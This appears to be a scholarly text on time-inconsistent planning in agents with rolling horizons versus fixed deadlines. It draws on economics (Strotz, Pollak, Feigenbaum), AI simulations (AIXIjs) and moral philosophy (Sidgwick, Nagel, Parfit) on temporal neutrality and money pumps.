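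A longer window doesn't help. A naive agent with N = 1,000 plans at step 1 to collect at step 1,000, at step 2 to collect at step 1,001, and so on, and never collects. Only an agent with N = 1 avoids this. It ignores later rewards, so it collects 1/2 immediately, which is more than any naive agent with a longer window ever gets.

An agent with a fixed deadline of T = 10 waits until step 10 and collects 10/11, as it planned from the start. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9, the nearest time-consistent substitute for a ten-step window, also collects. It takes 3/4 at step 3 because, at that point, the 4/5 available at step 4 is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

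An agent that gave all future steps equal weight, with no time limit, would have a different problem. It would have no best plan, because collecting one step later would always yield more. The agent with the rolling horizon has a best plan at every step but never carries it out.

### Two equilibria

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one for each step. Each player chooses only that step's action and judges the whole outcome by that step's weights. A solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a rule for all the players that none of them could gain by breaking alone, in any situation that might arise.

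If the player at step k+1 is going to collect, the player at step k should wait, because waiting brings (k+1)/(k+2), which is more than the k/(k+1) from collecting now. If the player at step k+1 is going to wait, the player at step k should collect, because any later collection falls outside its window and is worth nothing to it. Collecting and waiting must therefore alternate, which leaves exactly two equilibria. Either the players at odd steps collect, and the agent gets 1/2 at step 1, or the players at even steps collect, and it gets 2/3 at step 2.

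The same reasoning works for longer windows. The steps at which players are ready to collect must be exactly N apart, so there are N equilibria. With N = 10, the agent may collect at any step from 1 to 10. The best of these outcomes is 10/11, the same as an agent with a deadline at step 10 gets.

Both equilibria in the two-step case are far better than endless delay, but the agent's goal doesn't determine which one its selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose because it moves first, and that it would do best to wait and let the second player collect 2/3. But the second player could reason the same way. It is now the first of the players still to move, and it would prefer the other equilibrium, in which the player at step 3 collects 3/4. If every player switched in turn, the agent would again delay forever. The agent avoids this only if each self expects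 the next one to keep to the equilibrium already chosen.

Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning needs a stricter test than subgame perfection. He treats one person's planning problem together with that of a group whose members might renegotiate an agreement. The players here are in much the same position as that group.

A known final step would remove the ambiguity, since the agent could reason backwards from it. Suppose the offer lapses after step 100. The player at step 100 would collect, so the player at step 99 would wait, the player at step 98 would collect, and so on back to the start, where the agent waits once and collects at step 2. If the offer lapses after step 101 instead, the agent collects at step 1 by the same reasoning. An agent that cares about only two steps would change its first action because a deadline a hundred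 steps away moved by one step.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium always exists in their setting, but they are surprised by how little work there is on how the players might choose among several. They count this problem as another reason to give an agent consistent weights. They also state that all equilibria are equally good for everyone if, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, all the others are too. A rolling horizon violates this condition because the player at step 1 doesn't care whether the agent collects at step 3 or step 4, but the player at step 3 does.

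### Using up a limited stock

A rolling horizon does less damage when the agent can act a little at every step. The figures in the following example are a worked illustration and come from no published source. An agent has 100 units of a resource that earns no interest, and it decides at each step how much to use. Using c units gives it a satisfaction of log c, so an extra unit matters most when it is using little. To maximise the weighted sum of these satisfactions, the agent should divide its stock in proportion to the weights. At step k it therefore uses this share of whatever remains:

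(weight on step k) ÷ (sum of the weights on step k and all later steps).

With a fixed deadline of T = 10, the agent uses 1/10 of what remains at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, and so on until it uses everything left at step 10. This comes to 10 units at every step. With a rolling horizon of N = 10, the agent always has ten equally weighted steps in view, so it always uses 1/10 of what remains. It uses 10 units, then 9, then 8.1.

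| Step | Fixed deadline: units used | Rolling horizon: units planned at step 1 | Rolling horizon: units used | Rolling horizon: units remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.9 | 34.9 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 31.4 |

After ten steps, the agent with the rolling horizon still has 100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 34.9 units, although its first plan was to use them all. By its weights at step 1, this outcome is only as good as using about 6.2 units at each of the ten steps, which it could have done by starting with about 62 units and keeping to its first plan.

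A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 and no time limit uses the same amounts. Its weights also add up to 10, so it too uses a tenth of what remains at every step. The two agents differ only in their plans, since the geometric agent intended from the start to use 10, 9 and 8.1 units, while the agent with the rolling horizon at first intended to use 10 at every step.

A sophisticated agent with the rolling horizon can also behave in this way. Suppose it expects each later self to use some fixed share of whatever stock that self inherits. If it uses c units at step 1, the amount used at each of the next nine steps will be a fixed fraction of 100 − c. Taking logarithms turns those fractions into constants that c doesn't affect, so the agent maximises

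log c + 9·log(100 − c) + a constant,

and the best c is 10. How the later selves divide the stock makes no difference to how much the first should leave them. The economist Robert Pollak first showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents save the same under logarithmic utility, as Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, report. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls the shared plan "effectively consistent", because maximising a single, unchanging utility function would produce it too.

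The naive and sophisticated agents save the same share only because utility is logarithmic. Groneck and colleagues study a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the agent resists shifting consumption between periods and equals 1 in the logarithmic case. A sophisticated agent saves a larger share than a naive one when θ is above 1, and a smaller share when θ is below 1. This holds for any pattern of inconsistent weights, though it can fail if wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited. Their proof assumes a finite life and some positive weight on every future period, but a rolling horizon gives no weight to periods beyond it.

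A small case with a rolling horizon shows the same effect. Suppose the agent has 100 units to use over three steps, with N = 2. At step 1 it cares only about steps 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will keep half of what it saved for step 3. The naive agent overlooks this and uses 50 units at step 1 whatever θ is. The sophisticated agent also uses 50 if θ = 1. If θ = 2, it uses about 41, saving more to make up for the half that won't be used at step 2. If θ = 1/2, it uses about 67, saving less because only half of what it saves will be used at step 2.

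### What behaviour reveals about the limit

The match between the rolling horizon and the geometric discounter is part of a wider pattern. Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, considers naive households that live to a known age and keep re-planning their spending with weights that depend only on distance in time. Their utility functions belong to the same family that Groneck and colleagues use. Feigenbaum proves that if the interest rate is constant, each such set of weights has a time-consistent counterpart that depends only on the date and leads to exactly the same spending. The converse also holds.

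A household with logarithmic utility might care equally about the next H years and not at all about later ones. It then spends as if it discounted geometrically at a rate of 1/H a year, until the end of its life is within H years. From then on it spends as if it didn't discount at all. In Feigenbaum's worked example, households live from age 25 to 80 and look 19 years ahead. Their spending falls steeply until age 61, when the end of their lives comes within those 19 years, and then rises because their savings earn interest.

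An observer therefore cannot tell from spending alone whether an agent has a rolling horizon of ten steps or geometric weights with γ = 0.9, although only the geometric agent cares about anything beyond a ten-step window. Feigenbaum concludes that the observer must learn the household's plans at several ages, or see it choose between options that differ only in the future. Such choices are rare outside experiments. People often choose between one cookie now and two tomorrow, but they seldom have to commit in advance to one tomorrow or two the day after.

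An observer who wants to know the limit on an agent's goal may therefore have to set up the choice deliberately. One test is to offer one coat at step 10 or three at step 11. At step 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would plan to take the three, while an agent with a ten-step rolling horizon would plan to take the one.

A fixed deadline is easier to recognise in the spending example above than in the collecting problem. In the spending example, the agent with a fixed deadline uses a steady 10 units while the others use less and less. In the collecting problem, a naive agent with N = 2 that has waited for 1,000 steps has behaved exactly like an agent with a deadline at step 5,000, and their behaviour differs only when that deadline arrives.

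Feigenbaum's equivalence applies to agents that spend some proportion of their wealth at each moment, so it does not extend to the collecting problem. The agent in that problem waits forever for a reward it could have had, which no consistent agent with a best plan would do. Feigenbaum's description of weights like these as "at worst a benign form of bounded rationality" is fair for the household's savings, but not for an agent that ends up with nothing.

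A sophisticated agent can also reveal its inconsistency by changing its choice when an option it had turned down gets worse. A consistent agent would never do this, since its best option would still be the best. Suppose a sophisticated agent with N = 2 can take 1 unit at step 1, 2 units at step 2 or 3 units at step 3. At step 1 it would prefer the 2 units, but it foresees that at step 2 it would wait for the 3, which are worth nothing to it now. So it takes the single unit. If the last offer falls from 3 units to 1, the agent foresees that it would take the 2 units at step 2, so it waits for them. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that no single list of weights can reproduce everything a sophisticated agent does.

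Two agents with windows of the same length can behave quite differently, because behaviour may depend on what an agent can foresee as well as what it cares about. Feigenbaum's households know about the income they will earn beyond their window, and plan to spend it before the window closes. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, describes a planner who cannot foresee income beyond the window. In one of his examples, income peaks halfway through a life of 100 periods, with no interest or discounting. A planner who sees the whole of life borrows early, saves later and consumes the same amount throughout. With a shorter window, consumption rises and falls with income, and becomes level only once the end of life is in view.

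### Strotz's rule and Pollak's correction

Strotz proposed that people who know they will abandon their plans, and cannot prevent it, should reject any plan they won't follow and choose the best of the rest. He called this *consistent planning*. The principle is sensible, and one way to apply it is to look for an equilibrium among an agent's selves. But Strotz's own method of finding the plan was wrong, and it could be badly wrong for an agent with a rolling horizon.

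Strotz reasoned that a person will follow only plans that are best under geometric weights. The person should therefore replace their true weights with geometric ones that change at the same rate at the present moment. If λ(s) is the true weight at distance s, with λ(0) = 1, the replacement is

e^(λ′(0)·s),

where λ′(0) is the slope of the true weights at the present. Nothing else about the true weights matters under this rule.

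The weights in a rolling horizon are flat from the present to the edge of the window, so their slope at the present is zero. The replacement weight is then e⁰ = 1 at every distance, which means no discounting. The length of the window does not affect this weight, so the rule gives the same plan to an agent that cares about the next ten steps as to one that cares about the next thousand. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had 1,000 steps in which to use its 100 units. Strotz's rule would have it use 0.1 units at each step, which is only 1 unit over the ten steps it cares about at the start. If there were no final step, the rule would give no plan, because dividing the units equally among infinitely many steps leaves nothing for each.

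Strotz's derivation is mistaken because it restricts what the present self can decide. The present self controls a very short interval, but the plans for all other times fix the total it may use during that interval. It can therefore only move consumption around within the interval, and as the interval shrinks, only the slope of the weights affects that choice. A real decision-maker can also use more now and leave less for later.

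Pollak's correction gives the present self that power. Encarnacion describes the procedure in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak assumes the agent reconsiders its plan at a fixed number of dates. He starts from the last date and finds what the agent would do with each stock it might have left. He then finds the best choice at the date before, given how the last self will respond, and continues back to the beginning. Finally, he lets the number of dates grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, this procedure leads to the naive path, but Strotz's rule does not. For the agent with a ten-step window, the correct first amount is 10 units, a hundred times what Strotz's rule gives when the stock could last for 1,000 steps. According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

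Encarnacion objected that Pollak's procedure restricts what later selves may do, and so assumes the power to commit that the agent is supposed to lack. The objection is weak, because the procedure only predicts what the later selves would choose. As an alternative, Encarnacion kept Strotz's idea of substituting geometric weights, but chose them so that the present gets the same share of the total weight as before. For a ten-step window with the end far away, this gives γ = 0.9, and the agent again uses a tenth of what remains. But an agent that adopted these weights would have changed its goal instead of planning around it.

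### Rolling horizons in practice

Despite these problems, rolling horizons are common. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead could in principle put off a win forever, but Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example. The trouble would arise only if delaying one move longer kept leading to a slightly better result. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it.

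In finance, regulators and investors often measure risk over a period that moves forward with the calendar. In *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, Cohen and Elliott (2018) cite the Basel II banking rules, which measure market risk over ten days and credit risk over a year. They study an investor who judges a portfolio at each date by its risk-adjusted value a fixed number of periods later, and assume the investor is naive. They argue that an investor who thought about tomorrow's decision would have to consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies a day further off. Repeating the argument would push the horizon into the distant future, and the problem would disappear.

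This argument applies to an investor who looks only a year ahead because forecasting further is too hard, but not to an agent whose goal covers only what happens within the window. The sophisticated agent in the collecting problem considers choices at many later steps but gives no weight to rewards beyond the next step.

Cohen and Elliott show that their investor is inconsistent over time and propose a weaker standard that the investor can meet. They call a series of decisions *dependable* if, judged from an earlier date, the course the investor ends up following is worth at least as much as the plan the investor had on that date. The comparison covers the whole period up to a distant final date, by which the investor must have closed all positions.

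Their example, which they admit is contrived, has three periods and a window of two. The investor holds one asset and may sell it at any time, but cannot buy it back. In the first period the price rises by 1 or falls by 0.1. In the second it rises by 0.1 or falls by 10, and in the third it rises by 100 or falls by 0.1. Each outcome has a probability of one half. At the start, the investor sees the possible loss in the second period but not the possible gain in the third, so the investor plans to sell after the first. One period later, the window includes the third period, and the investor keeps the asset to the end.

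Adjusted for risk, the investor's original plan was worth about 0.19 at the start. The decisions the investor actually made were worth about −2.49 over the original two-period window, so the investor was inconsistent. Over all three periods, those decisions were worth about 0.47, so they were dependable.

Cohen and Elliott prove that decisions of this kind are always dependable if the investor can plan to stop investing at the end of the window. The old plan is then still available when the window moves, and the investor will abandon it only for one that is better over the longer period. If a decision commits the investor beyond the window, this guarantee no longer holds, and Cohen and Elliott advise looking further ahead.

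The outcome also depends on whether the offer ever lapses. If the offer in the collecting problem lapses after step 100, the naive agent waits until then and collects 100/101, which is more than the 2/3 it first planned to take, and its decisions are dependable. If the offer never lapses, every new plan is still better than the one before, but the agent gets nothing. Dependability is also judged by a standard the agent may not share. An agent that truly cares about only two steps has no reason at step 1 to welcome a larger reward at step 100.

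### Simulations of inconsistent agents

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested some of this theory in early simulations, reported in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They used AIXIjs, a web platform for demonstrating general learning agents in small artificial worlds. They gave their agent full knowledge of its environment, so that any odd behaviour would come from its weights or its planning method, not from mistaken beliefs. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 at once or follow a six-step route that gave no reward until the end, when it gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always following the route earned 33,000, while always taking the small reward earned 792.

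Lamont and colleagues compared three kinds of weights but did not test a rolling horizon with equal weights. With geometric weights, the agent took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and the large ones when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5, the two courses were close in value and the agent switched between them erratically, probably because its planning method only estimated the values. A second agent used a single list of weights that fell slowly with the date, which is consistent according to the theory. It took small rewards for about 100 steps, gradually switched to the large ones, and earned a total reward of 15,412. Its effective horizon grew over time, and they detected no inconsistent actions.

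The third agent had hyperbolic weights, which fall quickly at first and then more slowly, and it restarted them at every step. At one of the settings tested, it always planned to take the small reward now and set out for the large one at the next step. It made this plan 200 times, never set out, and earned 792. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating". Present bias can thus cause the same endless delay as excessive patience did in the collecting problem.

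The simulations also show some effects of a true rolling horizon, because the geometric agent's planner looked only ten steps ahead to keep the calculations manageable. Some of its plans were to follow the route to the large reward and then take small rewards for the last five steps, because the next large reward was beyond the ten-step window. When the window moved forward, the agent dropped the small rewards and followed the route again. Lamont and colleagues counted no inconsistent actions for this agent, but their test compared each action only with the plan made one step earlier, so it could miss changes to the later parts of a plan. In this environment those changes did not reduce the agent's total reward, which was still the full 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more.

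## Temporal neutrality and time-relative desire

*Temporal neutrality* is the view that the timing of a good or harm should not in itself affect how much one cares about it. Philosophers have used "neutrality" for two different demands, and a goal with a fixed deadline fails only one of them. Any goal with a time limit seems to conflict with the view as stated here, since a sale made on the last day counts toward the goal and the same sale made a day later does not.

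The first demand is to weight all times equally, so that at any given moment a coat sold at one future step counts as much as a coat sold at any other. The second, also called dynamic consistency, is to rank options the same way at every point in time. To show how the two differ, the table gives the agent's preference at step 1, and again at step 2, between selling one coat at step 10 and selling one at step 11.

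| Form of goal | Answer at step 1 | Answer at step 2 | Equal weight for all times | Same ranking from every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline, T = 10 | Step 10 | Step 10 | No | Yes |
| Rolling horizon, N = 10 | Step 10 | No preference | No | No |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Step 10 | Step 10 | No | Yes |
| Undiscounted and unbounded | No preference | No preference | Yes | Yes |

An argument for giving all times equal weight counts against fixed deadlines, rolling horizons and geometric discounting. Of the three, only rolling horizons also conflict with an argument that an agent's ranking of options should stay constant over time.

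### Equal concern for every part of a life

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave the classic statement of the first demand. He thought of a person's good as a mathematical whole whose parts fall at different moments of a lifetime, and he held that a difference in date alone cannot justify counting one part for more than another: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." In practice this mostly means not preferring a smaller good now to a greater one later. Sidgwick found that rule as self-evident as the axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals.

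The words "as such" leave room for exceptions. Sidgwick allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain. He also allowed that a week ten years from now might matter more than a week now, if the person will by then have more money or a greater capacity for happiness. The date itself doesn't matter in either case. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, adds a case that Sidgwick did not foresee. Some people think a life that goes from bad to good is better than one with the same goods and harms in the opposite order. Someone who believes this could arrange for the good things to come late and still care equally about every part of their life. Brink doesn't defend the belief, but he uses it to state the principle more exactly: the timing of a good or harm matters only so far as it affects the value of the life as a whole.

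If the principle applies to goals as well as to lives, the two shopkeepers are equally at fault on 2 December. Each gives full weight to a sale on 31 December and none to a sale on 1 January, and neither can justify this by a difference in what the sales are worth.

### Nagel's argument that reasons are timeless

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) contains an argument that fits the second demand better. Nagel argues against the view that people's reasons for acting come only from the desires they have at the time. On that view, someone who doesn't want to be a lawyer now, but knows they will want to be one in five years, has no reason yet to take the law school entrance test.

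1. To judge that one has a reason to do something now is to accept a justification for doing it, and accepting a justification can move a person to act.
2. People persist through time. The present is one time among others, and later times in a person's life are just as real.
3. A judgement about a reason can therefore be put without tenses. "There is a reason for me to practise law in five years' time" and, five years later, "there is a reason for me to practise law now" express the same judgement from two positions in time.
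4. If that judgement could move a person only in its present-tense form, the person would be treating their future self as less real than their present one.
5. So the tenseless judgement must carry the justification too, and whatever there will be a reason for later, there is already a reason to promote now.

Nagel then applied the same reasoning across different people and concluded that reasons are impersonal as well as timeless. Parfit (1984) reports in *Reasons and Persons* that Nagel later gave up the claim that reasons are impersonal.

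Philosophers have attacked the first step in particular. Nagel had argued that a desire need not be what moves a person to act. People who pursue a goal can always be correctly said to want it, but they may want it because they see a reason to pursue it, in which case the desire is not the source of the reason. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, calls this a bad argument that does not deserve its great influence. If he is right, someone who thinks that only present desires supply reasons can reject step 1 and will not be persuaded by the rest of the argument. Piper makes a milder objection in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She accepts that if a future end is a reason, it is a reason at all times, including now. But she doubts that this is enough to make anybody act without some present thought or expectation about the end. Her doubt is about motivation and does not challenge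 Nagel's conclusion about reasons.

That conclusion has a simple form in terms of weights. Suppose that a reason keeps its full strength when it is carried back to earlier times. Then the weight that an agent gives to step t should be the same at every earlier step k as it will be when step t arrives:

d(k,t) = d(t,t) for every k ≤ t.

A fixed deadline passes this test. Both sides are 1 up to step T and 0 afterwards, so the agent never ignores a reason it will have later. A rolling horizon fails because the agent always cares about the step it is on, which makes the right-hand side 1 for every t, while the left-hand side is 0 for any step beyond the window. This agent could respect all the reasons it will ever have only by weighting every future step equally, with no time limit.

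Geometric discounting is harder to classify. With weights written as γ^(t−k), a later reason counts for less now than it will when its time comes, so discounting fails the test. But the weights γ^t produce exactly the same preferences and pass. The classification therefore depends on whether it makes sense to compare a reason's strength on different dates. A rolling horizon fails even if the weights are rescaled, because it gives zero weight now to some reasons that will have positive weight later, and no multiple of zero is positive.

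### Arbitrary lines

Parfit asked whether a pattern of concern could be irrational in someone who knows all the facts and is thinking clearly. Followers of David Hume say it could not, because only a mistaken belief can make a desire irrational. Parfit disagreed, and used three attitudes to time to argue his case.

The first, a *bias towards the near*, is common. Someone with this bias cares less about pains and pleasures the further in the future they are. Parfit describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, because he prefers a moment's agony to the long discomfort of easing it off, then reversing the decision when the moment comes. He also imagines a man called Proximus, who has this bias, has no false beliefs and doesn't regret being as he is. Proximus will knowingly put off a pain even if the delay makes it worse.

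The second attitude, *Future-Tuesday Indifference*, is imaginary. A man with this attitude cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that the pain will be just as bad as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

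The third man has a *bias towards the next year*. He "cares equally about his future throughout the next year", and half as much about the rest. Parfit says that he would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. He resembles an agent with a rolling horizon of 12 months, except that the weight he gives to his future falls from 1 to 1/2 at the end of the 12 months, while the agent's falls to 0. The agent would therefore accept three years of pain starting in month 13 as readily as three weeks. Two months later, when the two ordeals are 11 and nine months away and count in full, both the man and the agent would switch to the shorter one.

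Parfit thinks the bias towards the near may be defensible, because the person's concern is proportional to how near the pain is. This defence doesn't apply to a man with a bias towards the next year, who cares half as much about a pain in 53 weeks as about one in 52. Parfit asks how the extra week can be a reason to care that much less. He makes the same objection to a man who gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further on. In each case, concern drops because of "a property which is purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line".

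The charge of arbitrariness is separate from the charge of inconsistency. The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference is open to both, since on Monday he chooses agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would gladly exchange it for a mild pain on Wednesday. A shopkeeper who never gives any weight to Tuesday sales, even on Tuesdays, is consistent, because her weights depend only on the date and so her rankings never change. Her indifference is still as strange as his. Proximus draws no sharp line but does reverse his decisions. By Parfit's standard, he may be less arbitrary than a perfectly consistent agent that stops caring at its deadline.

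### Relative to persons but not to times

Parfit's second argument concerns the Self-interest Theory, his name for the view that a rational person does whatever is best for themselves over their whole life. The theory lets people favour themselves over others but not the present over the future. Parfit thinks this combination is unstable.

He developed the argument from two questions that Sidgwick had put side by side. Why should I give up my own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else? And why should I give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future? A believer in self-interest wants to treat the first question as a serious challenge and the second as foolish. But the obvious answer to the second, that a pain is no less painful for being further off, has a parallel for the first, since a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. If the self-interested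 person may reply that a pain isn't theirs, Proximus may reply that it isn't happening now.

Parfit draws an analogy between the words "I" and "now". The first picks out a person and the second a time, and someone deciding what to do is always asking what *I* should do *now*. Parfit argues that if reasons can depend on who the agent is, they can also depend on when the agent is acting. That leaves two stable positions. One is neutral between persons as well as times, as some moral theories are. The other, which he calls the Present-aim Theory, is relative to both and tells people to do what would best fulfil the desires they have at the time of acting. In the version he prefers, some desires are open to rational criticism.

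An opponent might answer that every later time in my life will be "now" for me, whereas other people will never be "me". Parfit grants that this has some force, but adds that even if it refutes Proximus, it does not save the Self-interest Theory. A Present-aim theorist can also require people to care equally about all parts of their future, as long as the theory does not require this to be their main concern.

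The argument gives a rolling horizon a partial defence. "Sell as much as possible in the next 30 days" is a *time-relative desire*, meaning that its content depends on when somebody holds it, whereas "Sell as much as possible by 31 December" describes the same sales whenever anyone says it. If a critic objects that January's sales are as good as December's, the shopkeeper with the rolling horizon can answer that a rival's sales are as good as the shopkeeper's own, and that nobody calls it irrational to ignore the rival's.

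But this defence supports a special status only for the present, so it gives no reason to draw a line 30 days later. An agent with a one-step horizon does draw its line at the present, and Parfit considers what that would mean for someone who cares only about pleasure and pain. This person is in agony that will end for good in a minute. They can stop it at once by pressing a button, but it will return a few minutes later and last for fifty years. Because they care only about the present moment, they press the button. Parfit calls caring only about the present absurd, which is consistent with his own Present-aim Theory. That theory tells people to act on the desires they have now, but those desires can be about any time.

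### Three deadlines

A fixed deadline also sets a cutoff, so Parfit's question about the 53rd week seems to apply to it, but whether it does depends on where the deadline came from.

Suppose a campaign worker tries to win votes for a candidate until the polls close at ten o'clock on election night. A supporter won over at eleven is no use to the campaign. The worker's indifference to anything after ten is not a bias about time, because the timing affects what the support is worth, and Brink's version of the principle allows for that. In the notation of weights and outcomes, the outcome r(t) drops to zero after the polls close, while the weight d(k,t) could stay at 1 forever. The goal "win this election" needs no time limit and would lead to the same behaviour as a goal that ends at ten o'clock. The behaviour would differ only if the date moved. If a court extends voting by a day, someone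 who wants to win the election will carry on canvassing, but an agent whose goal ends at ten o'clock will stop.

Suppose a fundraiser's employer says, "Raise as much as you can by 31 March." A pound that arrives on 1 April is worth as much as one that arrives the day before. The reason for the deadline comes from the instruction, since the employer may need to close the year's accounts or want the fundraiser for another job in April. A date a week later might have done just as well, but the employer had to choose some date. Parfit allows for lines like this. He stipulates that the man who helps only people within a mile of his home is not following a policy for limiting how much he gives. Someone who did follow such a policy would have a reason to draw a line, even if they had no reason to draw it at exactly one mile.

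The fundraiser who cares about the date because the employer does will keep going if the employer extends it. The same defence applies to a rolling horizon. A shop short of cash might sensibly tell its manager to think only about the next 30 days, every day, until things improve. A manager who follows that instruction does not have an arbitrary attitude to time, though the plans may keep changing.

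The third case is an agent that gives full weight to every sale up to midnight on 31 December and none to any sale afterwards, for no further reason. The customers, coats and profits would be the same after midnight as before. Nobody has asked the agent to stop, and it would not welcome an extension. Parfit's charge applies in full here, even though the cutoff is a date and not a distance from the present, because indifference to future Tuesdays also depends on the date. The cutoff stays fixed, unlike the edge of a rolling horizon, but that doesn't give the agent a reason for it.

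Some of Parfit's own remarks suggest a reply for this agent. He accepts that whims need not be irrational, and repeats Nagel's example of somebody who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. He also observes that far more things are worth caring about than anyone has room for. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less, and does not think this was a mistake. A shopkeeper who wants this year's sales to break the record, and has no view about next year's, seems no more irrational than Parfit was.

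The reply that the agent is pursuing one good thing among many works as long as the agent merely leaves later sales alone. It is less convincing when the agent has to choose and sells one coat in December rather than a thousand in January. The agent is then treating a much better outcome of the same kind as worthless because of its date, which is what Parfit found irrational in the man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

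### Whether timing can ever matter

The arbitrariness charge is complicated by *future bias*, a widespread preference for pains to be past and pleasures to be still to come, which suggests that timing sometimes matters. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had an operation that requires the patient to be awake and in pain. The nurse knows that he is either a patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday and was given a drug that removed the memory, or one who will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would much rather have had the ten hours, and he thinks most people would agree.

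If future bias is reasonable, Sidgwick's principle cannot rest on the claim that timing is always irrelevant. People's inability to change the past does not explain why they care less about it. As Parfit points out, a prisoner who is certain to be tortured this afternoon cannot change that either, but will still be relieved when it is over.

According to Parfit, someone who wants to condemn the bias towards the near has two options, both uncomfortable. One is to condemn future bias as well, and insist that the patient should hope for the single hour still to come. The other is to say that time really passes, so past pain can be ignored because it is gone for good, while future pain still matters because it will arrive however distant it is. To test this second option, Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his mother is dying in another country and will suffer terribly for months. The next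 day he learns that she has already suffered for those months and died. If past pain did not matter, this news should greatly relieve him, but Parfit is sure that it would not.

Neither response justifies a rolling horizon. If all biases about time are irrational, so is a bias towards the next N steps. If the passage of time justifies ignoring the past, it does so because past events will never be present again. This reason doesn't apply to events just beyond the window, which will be present in N steps' time. At most, future bias could show that one relation to the present matters, and it doesn't follow that being more than 30 days away matters.

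Latham and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, use the term normative hybridism for the common position that condemns the bias towards the near but permits future bias. They look for a single argument against both biases. The general objection that temporal location is irrelevant would not persuade many hybridists, who think the past and future really differ. So Latham and colleagues consider the less direct argument that if people's time biases vary with something clearly irrelevant, the biases are probably not a response to reasons at all.

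Philosophers arguing against future bias had suggested that people have it only about their own lives, or only about pleasures and pains and not about things like being betrayed by a friend. Latham and colleagues report that experiments have found neither pattern. They propose that whether an event is good or bad, and what kind of experience it is, might affect both biases. In one of their experiments, participants imagine having taken a pill that prevents a fatal disease but at some point causes three days of side effects, which are intense pain, intense pleasure, depression or euphoria, depending on the version. They imagine waking after a restless night, unable for a moment to remember whether the three days have already happened, and then say whether they would prefer them to be in the past or the future.

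An argument of this type uses an uneven pattern of preferences as evidence that something other than reasons is producing them. It could therefore count against human time biases but not against a rolling horizon, because an agent that gives weight 1 to every outcome inside its window and 0 to every outcome outside it shows no such unevenness. Any criticism of that agent would have to be Parfit's original one, that the edge of the window does not justify a difference in concern.

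### Pains, pleasures and other goals

Nearly all these examples are about a person's own pleasures and pains, where the case for neutrality is strongest. Parfit himself says the best examples of irrational concern are desires about possible pains and pleasures. A pain next year will hurt the same person just as much, and that person will care about it when it comes. Similarly, Brink explains that the traditional justification for giving up something now for a greater good later is *compensation*, meaning that the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. If one person makes a sacrifice for another, the one who loses gets nothing back, and many philosophers think this is why fairness between people differs from prudence within one life.

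A goal such as selling coats need not involve compensation. If an agent with a deadline on 31 December gives up one sale that day for three on 1 January, the January sales do not compensate it for the loss unless it cares about them, and on 1 January it will not. An agent with a rolling horizon is more like Parfit's people, because on 1 January it will care about that day's sales and wish it had prepared for them. The argument from compensation therefore applies to some extent to a rolling horizon, but very little to a fixed deadline.

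Most goals concern the world and not the agent's own experience, so it would also matter if people were less biased about time when they think about others. Parfit believed they were, at least about the past. He was indifferent to his own past pains but thought he would be deeply distressed to learn of his mother's. The evidence does not clearly support him. The experiments that Latham and colleagues cite found no difference between people's preferences about their own past and future and those about someone else's. However, Parfit's example involves grief for a dead parent, and a general comparison might miss an effect confined to such cases.

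## Whether inconsistency over time is a defect

A sharp cut-off may be arbitrary under either kind of time limit, but only the rolling horizon makes an agent inconsistent over time. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether that is a defect or just a peculiarity. The usual argument that it is a defect points out that other people can make money from it:

1. The agent's ranking of two options reverses at a predictable time.
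2. Before the reversal, a trader can sell the agent a commitment to the option it prefers at that point. After the reversal, the trader can sell it a release from the commitment.
3. The agent then has what it would have had without trading, minus the price of both trades.
4. An agent that accepts a sure loss is irrational.

Such a series of trades is called a *money pump*, or *Dutch book*. Suppose an agent with a rolling horizon of ten steps will receive 3 units at step 11 if nobody intervenes. At step 1, a trader offers it 1 unit at step 10 instead, for an immediate fee of 0.1 units. The agent pays because the 3 units lie outside its window. At step 2, the window reaches step 11, and the trader offers to restore the 3 units for another 0.1. The agent pays again because the 3 units now count in full. It has spent 0.2 units to get back what it had at the start.

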